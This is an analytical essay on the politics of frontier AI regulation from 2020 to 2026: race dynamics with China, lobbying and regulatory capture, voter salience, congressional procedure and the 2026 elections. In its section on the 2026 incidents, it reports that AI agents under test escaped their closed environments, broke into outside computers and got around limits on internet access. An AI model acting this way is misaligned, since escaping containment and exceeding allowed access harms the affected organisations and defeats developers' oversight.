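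Most of the productivity gain would also come from the many businesses that use AI, and only a little from the few companies that train frontier models. A hospital can use last year's model while a developer tests the next one. The growth argument is therefore stronger against complicated rules for businesses that use AI than against testing or reporting duties for frontier developers.

Companies can still pressure a government over its rules by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models for text and images in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its complaint mainly concerned privacy law, but the announcement gave other governments a reason to worry that strict rules would leave their businesses with older technology.

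### Racing and restraint as a payoff table

Fear of falling behind China predates GPT-3. In July 2019 The Intercept (2019) mocked a Politico article full of such warnings. An expert in the Politico article, who was asking for more public money, pointed out that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while the US government's investment was only several billion.

By 2026 politicians were using the same comparison with China to argue against limits on AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development, saying "we will lose our edge to China" (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

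Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, is a simple way to examine this argument. Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American number before the Chinese one.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
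| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China restrains its companies (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Restraint slows a country's companies enough to lose them the lead.
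- The lead brings a large and lasting advantage.
- The advantage is worth more than the added risk of a disaster.
- Neither country can check or enforce the other's promises.

The third assumption is the most disputed. Racing while a rival holds back is better for a country than joint restraint only if the gain exceeds the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the country's loss from one. If that loss would be 50 times the gain, racing becomes the worse choice once it adds more than 2 percentage points to the risk. Two officials can therefore agree on everything about China and still choose differently because they disagree about how much racing adds to the risk.

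If both governments thought the danger was high enough, the 3s and 4s in the table would swap. Each would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Katja Grace makes a similar point about machines that nobody can control in her essay on slowing down AI. Trust would still be difficult, because a country that held back alone would get its worst outcome.

The table also has only two choices, while real rules vary widely. A moratorium would stop American companies from improving their models, but a duty to report training runs would barely slow them. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, made this distinction in the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead.

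Johnson weakened his argument by adding that the companies should slow down by themselves if they wanted to. A voluntary slowdown would help China just as much as a compulsory one of the same length. His position makes more sense as an objection to government control than as a strategy for staying ahead of China.

### China's rules and American chips

China's experience is partial evidence against the assumption that any binding rule is enough to make a country lose the AI race. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, when the United States had no comparable law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several tests, despite American restrictions on chip sales.

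China's example is good evidence against the claim that any regulation means defeat. It is much weaker evidence that a country can safely restrain frontier development, because China did not do so. Its rules dealt mainly with what public chatbots wrote and left its laboratories fairly free to compete.

The United States could also slow China directly by restricting its access to chips, as it did in October 2022. A government that believed strongly in the race would be expected to keep such controls tight. Common Dreams' *Will Democrats Finally Get Real About AI?* (2026) therefore accuses Trump of contradicting himself, since he used competition with China to justify overriding state laws while preparing to let Nvidia sell China advanced chips. His administration answered that China would otherwise develop its own chips faster, and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on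 American chips. This view is coherent, but it treats Chinese access to computing power as a manageable risk. Requiring tests of American models would surely have helped Chinese developers less than selling them advanced chips.

Both parties made the rivalry argument. In 2023 the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's goals for AI policy included American innovation, leadership and national security as well as responsible use. His colleagues could agree with all these goals without deciding which to put first when they conflicted.

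### Why a binding agreement is blocked

A treaty could in principle change the payoffs by making each country's restraint depend on the other's. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a treaty is close to impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate most of the leading companies itself because they are based there, so it sees no reason to accept limits from abroad. China won't let outsiders inspect its companies' confidential weights and training methods. Without inspections, neither government could be sure that the other was complying.

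Other countries have little power to break the deadlock. Many depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of strict rules. The United Nations usually needs consensus, which tends to produce weak texts, and can't force a powerful state to comply. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits or clearer principles won't resolve a conflict of interests.

Smaller countries may have given up less than some accounts suggest. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an essay by a former chief of staff at the OECD, refers to a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. None of these countries could impose such measures on the United States or China.

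The essay also gives an example of countries overcoming a similar dilemma. Governments have long cut corporate tax to compete for companies, and each fears losing business if it raises its rate alone. In 2021 they agreed through the OECD on a minimum rate of 15 percent, but Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he returned to office. Such agreements are possible but fragile when the most powerful member can leave. An AI agreement would also be harder to verify, because a foreign inspector could not examine a secret training run as easily as tax officials can inspect a company's accounts.

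The obstacles to a treaty explain why there is no international limit on frontier models, but they explain much less about domestic law. The EU, California and New York all adopted rules without waiting for China, and Congress could have required American companies to report on their models without giving foreign inspectors any access.

### How much companies spent

Lobbying lets companies press the arguments about growth and China on officials directly. In Washington, it grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Disclosure records show that 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

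The new AI companies spent little on lobbying at first. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that figure covers all the subjects it lobbied on. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in four years and reached $175 million in 2025.

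These totals show how much companies wanted access to officials, but not what they obtained. Companies also have more reason to lobby when a legislature is considering strict rules, so high spending can be a response to the threat of regulation as well as a reason regulation doesn't pass.

### Interviews about regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A useful rule that a company persuaded officials to adopt would not count, nor would a harmful one that officials adopted without industry influence.

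The researchers conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, including one group interview, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials discuss |
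| Advocacy | 13 | Companies argue their case to officials directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or employ researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what officials learn about AI |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious companies and experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most also thought that American AI policy had not been captured so far. The counts show how many experts recognised each channel, not how strongly it affected any law, and the list they saw may have prompted some answers. No one then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part, which made the experts freer to criticise but left out the people who knew most about the companies' lobbying.

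Casper and colleagues provide some support for the concern about universities. They report that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. These ties don't make the faculty's research wrong, but a senator seeking an adviser without them would have had a limited choice.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. In their view, arguments about growth and rivalry often serve to make capture look respectable.

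One group of researchers urges policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency, but acknowledges that its study does not measure the extent of capture. News articles mostly report unusual or controversial events, so counting examples in them can't show how often lobbying succeeds. A minister may also sincerely believe that a rule would harm growth, whether or not a lobbyist has told her so.

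### OpenAI's paper and the French reversal

In a September 2022 paper on the draft AI Act, OpenAI argued to European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. TIME published the paper in June 2023. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites OpenAI's paper as an example of regulatory capture. As OpenAI had asked, Parliament's version of the Act did not treat every general-purpose system as high-risk.

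But Slovenia had proposed a still more lenient approach in the Council ten months before OpenAI sent its paper, and the Commission's original design already tied a system's risk to how it was used, so officials might well have reached the same result without OpenAI's lobbying. Parliament also added separate duties for foundation models, so OpenAI got only part of what it wanted despite its access to the people writing the law. Altman had objected to such duties in May 2023 and suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

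The case that lobbying influenced policy is stronger for France, where the government proposed duties for developers in 2022 and opposed them in 2023. French entrepreneurs founded Mistral AI in between. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the company and a shareholder.

Even in Mistral's case, the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the French government's own motives. Ministers wanted a national competitor to the American companies and might have protected Mistral without any lobbying. Establishing influence would require evidence of what the government would have done otherwise, such as internal papers showing that officials changed their minds after meeting the company.

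### Election money on both sides

Since 2025 companies and investors have also put money into American elections through super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited sums supporting or attacking candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one called Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate super PACs and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

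Supporters of regulation responded in November 2025, when the former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, announced a rival network called Public First. They hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an organisation in the network in February 2026.

A super PAC can affect policy without winning many elections, since other legislators may avoid a subject that brings expensive attacks. But super PAC money arrived too late to explain why Congress did nothing in 2023 and 2024. Lobbying by large companies did not always succeed afterwards either. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that they had lobbied for.

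Donations are also a poor guide to what a donor wanted on AI policy. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had endorsed California's SB 1047 that August, but the president he helped elect cancelled the federal reporting duty and later tried to stop states from regulating AI.

### Companies that asked for regulation

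Economists have long suspected companies that ask for regulation of trying to exclude competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, says that a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller one. It also warns that campaigners with sincere concerns can make such rules respectable, giving industry lobbyists an opening. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers in a hurry are especially likely to depend on dominant companies for expertise, so quick regulation could increase regulatory capture.

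*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shares the distrust of a central regulator but doubts that technology companies are the main threat. These companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, while teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies could press a regulator to protect their work from AI.

OpenAI's record doesn't fit either theory neatly. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but a year later the company opposed California's SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead. Congress had no comparable bill ready to pass. The laws that California and New York later adopted exempt smaller companies from the main duties, so they don't protect large developers from competition by start-ups.

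In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, together with Musk, called for more government oversight. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the call may have been motivated more by money than by safety, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' funds very quickly. A slowdown that applied to everyone would let each company save on training without falling behind the others. The executives had also not said clearly how much oversight they would accept, and later that month they signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

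Whatever the companies' motives, Trump first responded by dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press. Lobbying by those companies can't explain why he refused what they were publicly requesting. Investors, chip makers and other developers may still have wanted fewer rules, and earlier lobbying may have helped form his views. But he had his own reasons to resist, since he considered AI vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries.

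## Low salience, legislative procedure and the effect of shocks

From 2023 onward, most Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules for AI, but very few ranked AI among their main concerns. This suggests another explanation for the slow response: legislators act only when voters care enough about an issue to punish them for ignoring it. This explanation can be tested against events in 2026, when attention to AI rose sharply after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

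### Three theories of political attention

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of each other. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the people in power want to act. It usually closes soon. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that even a shocking event will change little if no bill is ready or the president opposes one.

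In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that legislators can follow only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists, agencies and the industries concerned, and policy barely changes for years. When the public starts to see a subject differently, new people and committees get involved, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. Applied to AI, their theory predicts a long period in which policy promotes the technology, followed by a burst of rules.

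In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what happens after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. For example, Congress had debated liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later. He thought disasters mattered most when organised groups were ready to use them, and did not change laws automatically. His work predicts weak rules for AI until a visible accident, and a better chance of strict rules afterwards.

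### High support and low priority

Pollsters seldom asked Americans about regulating AI before ChatGPT. When researchers at Oxford did so in 2018, 82 percent agreed that AI and robots needed careful management. Respondents could agree with this without considering AI a priority, so to measure salience, a pollster has to ask how AI compares with other problems.

By 2026 several pollsters were doing so. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters to rate 16 issues. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports surveys by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that let people choose several priorities for the president and Congress. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose their top issue and then a second one. The table shows Americans' answers about rules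 for AI or its pace beside their answers about priorities.

| Year | Views on rules or pace | Priority given to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Pew's list of issues for the midterm elections did not include AI |
| 2023 | 67% of adults who had heard of ChatGPT worried more that government would regulate chatbots too little than too much (Pew) | |
| 2024 | 58% of adults worried more that government would regulate AI too little (Pew) | Pew's list of issues for the presidential election did not include AI |
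| 2025 | 80% wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development (Gallup) | 7% named AI as a priority in December (Navigator) |
| 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 1% named AI as their top issue in June (Echelon), 16% named it as a priority in September (Navigator) |

The survey questions about people's views differ too much to show a trend. But Navigator measured priorities twice, nine months apart, and the share naming AI as a priority more than doubled. Even in the second survey, 60 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

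How important voters say AI is depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2026, 44 percent of voters rated AI "very important" to their vote, but respondents could give that rating to every issue on the list. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first with 84 percent. A senator reading the Echelon figure would conclude that almost nobody would vote against her over AI. That matters more to her than a large majority that favours rules on AI but votes on other issues.

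### More attention and more regulation after ChatGPT

The forum post that measured the lag between AI capabilities and rules also examined whether public attention leads to regulation, by comparing its list of regulatory events with worldwide news coverage and Google searches. The listed events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month after it. Those rates imply only about 14 events in the eight years before the launch and about 37 in the three years after it.

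The timing fits Baumgartner and Jones, but it does not prove that attention caused the rules. In the author's statistical tests of which series moved first, more public searching tended to come before more positive news coverage, a pattern that chance would produce about six times in a thousand. Coverage did not predict later searching. The amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation either, once searches were taken into account. The tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, coverage and laws all rose together because the models were improving.

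The count also includes laws proposed before the surge in public attention. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the Act would have added events to the list after 2022 even without that surge. But public attention may well have influenced the Act's content, since Parliament wrote its rules for foundation models after ChatGPT launched.

The burst of rules coincided with the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data, which is some evidence against the idea that regulation needs a disaster. Governments seem to have responded to AI because it had become prominent, whether or not people were frightened of it.

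### How well the theories fit 2020 to 2025

Until late 2022, American AI policy looked much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Specialists in agencies, research bodies and companies wrote strategies and spending bills, and most voters took no notice. The release of ChatGPT then drew in legislators who had never worked on AI.

Kingdon's theory explains why the same product had different effects in Brussels and Washington. The EU was already negotiating a bill, so Parliament could add duties for developers within months. American senators recognised the problem but had no agreed proposal, and spent 2023 holding forums. By 2025 several tested drafts existed, including California's, but the new president opposed binding rules for developers.

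Birkland's theory fits this period least well. China, the EU and California all adopted rules without an AI accident comparable to an oil spill to prompt them.

Legislators did not always wait for voters to demand a law. Congress subsidised chip factories in 2022, and California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, although neither subject was a leading concern in national polls. In both cases, political leaders wanted a law. Low salience did not prevent them from acting, but it meant that leaders who preferred to do nothing would lose few votes for it at the next election.

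### Sixty votes, a veto and rival committees

Opponents of most bills in the Senate can prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. This tactic, the filibuster, lets 41 senators stop a bill that most of Congress supports. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on data centres' electricity costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, which is why Republicans could put their moratorium on state AI laws into one. But the Senate's rules largely confine such bills to taxes and spending, so they are poorly suited to imposing safety duties.

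The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Overrides are rare, although Congress used one to pass the defence bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act.

Committees slow legislation earlier in the process. Each controls bills in its own area, and its chair gains influence and publicity from keeping control of a popular subject. AI touches on commerce, energy, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and employment, so several committees can claim it. A single committee for AI would simplify negotiation, but existing chairs would have to give up some of their power.

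These obstacles can't be the whole explanation, since no frontier AI bill in Congress got far enough in 2023 or 2024 to face a filibuster or a veto. Britain's government has a large majority in the House of Commons and no equivalent of the 60-vote rule, but it has not legislated on frontier models either.

### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, using software and the internet, without a person directing each one. Developers test agents for hacking ability in environments that are supposed to be closed. In 2026, agents under test got out of these environments and broke into computers at Hugging Face and, in the case of Anthropic's models, at three organisations. Anthropic's tests began in April, three months before the company disclosed the problem.

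OpenAI then announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training and its outside hacking tests. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and campaigns for slower AI development, thinks two events did most to build support for action in Congress. They were the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin does not show how many votes either event changed, but politicians did begin to discuss the subject more.

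The incidents only partly resembled Birkland's disasters. They were sudden and alarming, and involved something researchers had predicted for years. But nobody died, the direct victims were a handful of organisations, and outsiders depended on the developers for much of what they knew. Unlike an oil spill, the incidents caused no damage that most voters could see.

### Trump's accord with the companies

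Republican leaders responded cautiously. On 15 September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies' warnings about human extinction were overstated. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal that would get a vote soon. Several senators said there was no in-depth discussion of AI regulation at their party's policy lunch that day.

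President Trump called the issue a "hoax". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had great power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law.

Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and outside auditors assess their safety. This went further than their 2023 promises to the White House, under which each company could judge its own testing. But according to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". No federal law requires a company to correct a serious fault that an auditor finds.

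In March the administration had also published a framework for AI legislation, which Trump had ordered his advisers to draft in December 2025. In it, the administration asked Congress to protect children and intellectual property, prevent censorship and surges in electricity costs, and teach Americans to use AI. These aims do not include mandatory testing of frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

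Members of Congress had several bills ready. The most comprehensive was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026, a month before the companies disclosed the break-ins. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Who would run it |
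|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require public safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security |
| Testing bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | Energy Department |
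| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | A new agency |

Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that California dropped. Because the order could cover internal use, it would apply to a model that escaped during testing, a case the EU's law covers less clearly.

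In return, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety campaigners opposed it for that reason. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace the state rules with a federal standard, though states could not adopt stricter rules.

The bills also show why committee rivalry is hard to avoid. They give the work to three existing departments and one new agency, and a different Senate committee oversees each department. Trahan defended choosing the Commerce Department, saying it would work in public rather than inside the national security agencies. In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks, although she would probably chair the committee if her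 party won.

### The November election and its exit polls

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

Lau and colleagues also write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". They rely on an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. According to Broadband Breakfast, however, only 23 percent chose "crucial", and the subject came last of the five in the poll, behind government corruption at 90 percent and the cost of living at 89 percent.

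Several news organisations published similar results, but these did not independently confirm one another because they came from the same survey. According to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an Associated Press story, the polling firm SSRS surveyed more than 100,000 voters for the Associated Press, NBC, CBS and other clients. The outlets described the result differently. The Associated Press wrote that about a quarter of voters called "AI" crucial, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described "AI data centers" as a major factor for more than half.

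As reported, the exit poll does not separate concern about AI safety from concern about electricity prices. Voters worried about rogue AI agents, power bills or losing their jobs could all have given the same answer. About six in ten voters in the poll expected AI to do more harm than good to society, and CBS News adds that these voters also tended to oppose a local data centre. This correlation does not show which attitude decided anyone's vote.

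Other surveys come closer to separating them:

- In Pew's October survey, 54 percent of voters rated energy policy very important and 44 percent said so of AI. In a separate question, 61 percent disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby.
- Navigator asked in September what worried people about data centres. The most common answer, at 44 percent, was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs.
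- In August researchers let 1,000 adults explain their views on data centres in their own words, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent, distrust of AI and its makers in 13 percent and utility costs in 10 percent.

The last two surveys differ on electricity, probably because Navigator showed people a list and combined energy use with cost. In the August survey, only a minority of those who opposed data centres cited distrust of AI as a reason, even though the break-ins had been in the news for weeks.

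Anger about electricity also began before the July incidents, so they can't have started it. WTOP News' *Voters’ anger at high electricity bills and data centers* (2025), another Associated Press story, describes power bills as a key issue in the New Jersey and Virginia elections of November 2025. Democrats also unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission that month.

The pattern of high support and low priority remained after the 2026 election. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found that only 1 percent of voters voted mainly because of AI. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug companies. Echelon's figure in June, before the incidents, was also 1 percent.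 The pollsters asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but neither result suggests that AI had become the deciding issue for many voters.

### Where legislation stood in early December

Democrats were still a month from taking control, and any bill the old Congress did not pass would lapse in January. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that legislators had not agreed on the core of a law, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee.

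The last question had already divided Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but according to Lau and colleagues some future committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he wanted such a committee.

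Trahan was meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reports, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes answered Democratic objections, but Obernolte had not accepted them, so the bill could lose its Republican author. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus to draft AI bills and inform Congress quickly about incidents.

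Even with the new majorities, including 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are achievable but that a veto-proof majority would probably require another shock. He suggests that in the meantime Congress hold hearings, question Trump's nominees and add AI measures to bills the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill.

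Congress moved faster on issues related to AI safety. On 1 December, it sent Trump the permitting bill. Leaders of both parties also supported using the defence bill to limit chip exports, after a scandal over possible Chinese espionage involving Nvidia.

The Nvidia case was also a shock. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through foreign data centres, and a week later it placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed. Officials may have been preparing the rule already, but they could issue it without Congress because they had the legal power, as they had in October 2022. They had no similar power to stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

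### How the theories fared in 2026

This difference is consistent with earlier crises. Chatham House compared the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid pandemic, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and legal powers but rarely create new ones. Central banks could act within days in 2008. During Covid, governments disagreed about the origin of the disease and which experts to trust, and built few lasting international arrangements. Trump's use of the word "hoax" started a similar dispute over whether the AI incidents were a crisis.

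Kingdon's theory best explains what happened in Washington. After July 2026, many legislators recognised a problem and had bills that addressed it, but the president and the Republican leaders did not want a binding law. But the theory is so flexible that people can nearly always find a missing condition after a bill fails. It will face a stricter test in 2027, when Democrats run both chambers but Trump can still veto their bills.

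Baumgartner and Jones correctly predicted a burst of activity after years of little change. The burst appeared in polls, new bills and state laws, but not in federal law on frontier models. In later work they argued that institutions with many obstacles to change resist pressure for longer and then change more abruptly. Congress is such an institution, so its inaction is consistent with their argument but doesn't yet confirm it.

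Birkland was right that shocks draw attention to an issue, and he was cautious about whether they lead to laws. The incidents gave campaigners a concrete example and put AI on the agenda of politicians who had ignored it. Less than five months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the Associated Press's report of 4 December. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and it had been debating oil spills for far longer. By that standard, it is too early to conclude that the shock failed to produce legislation.
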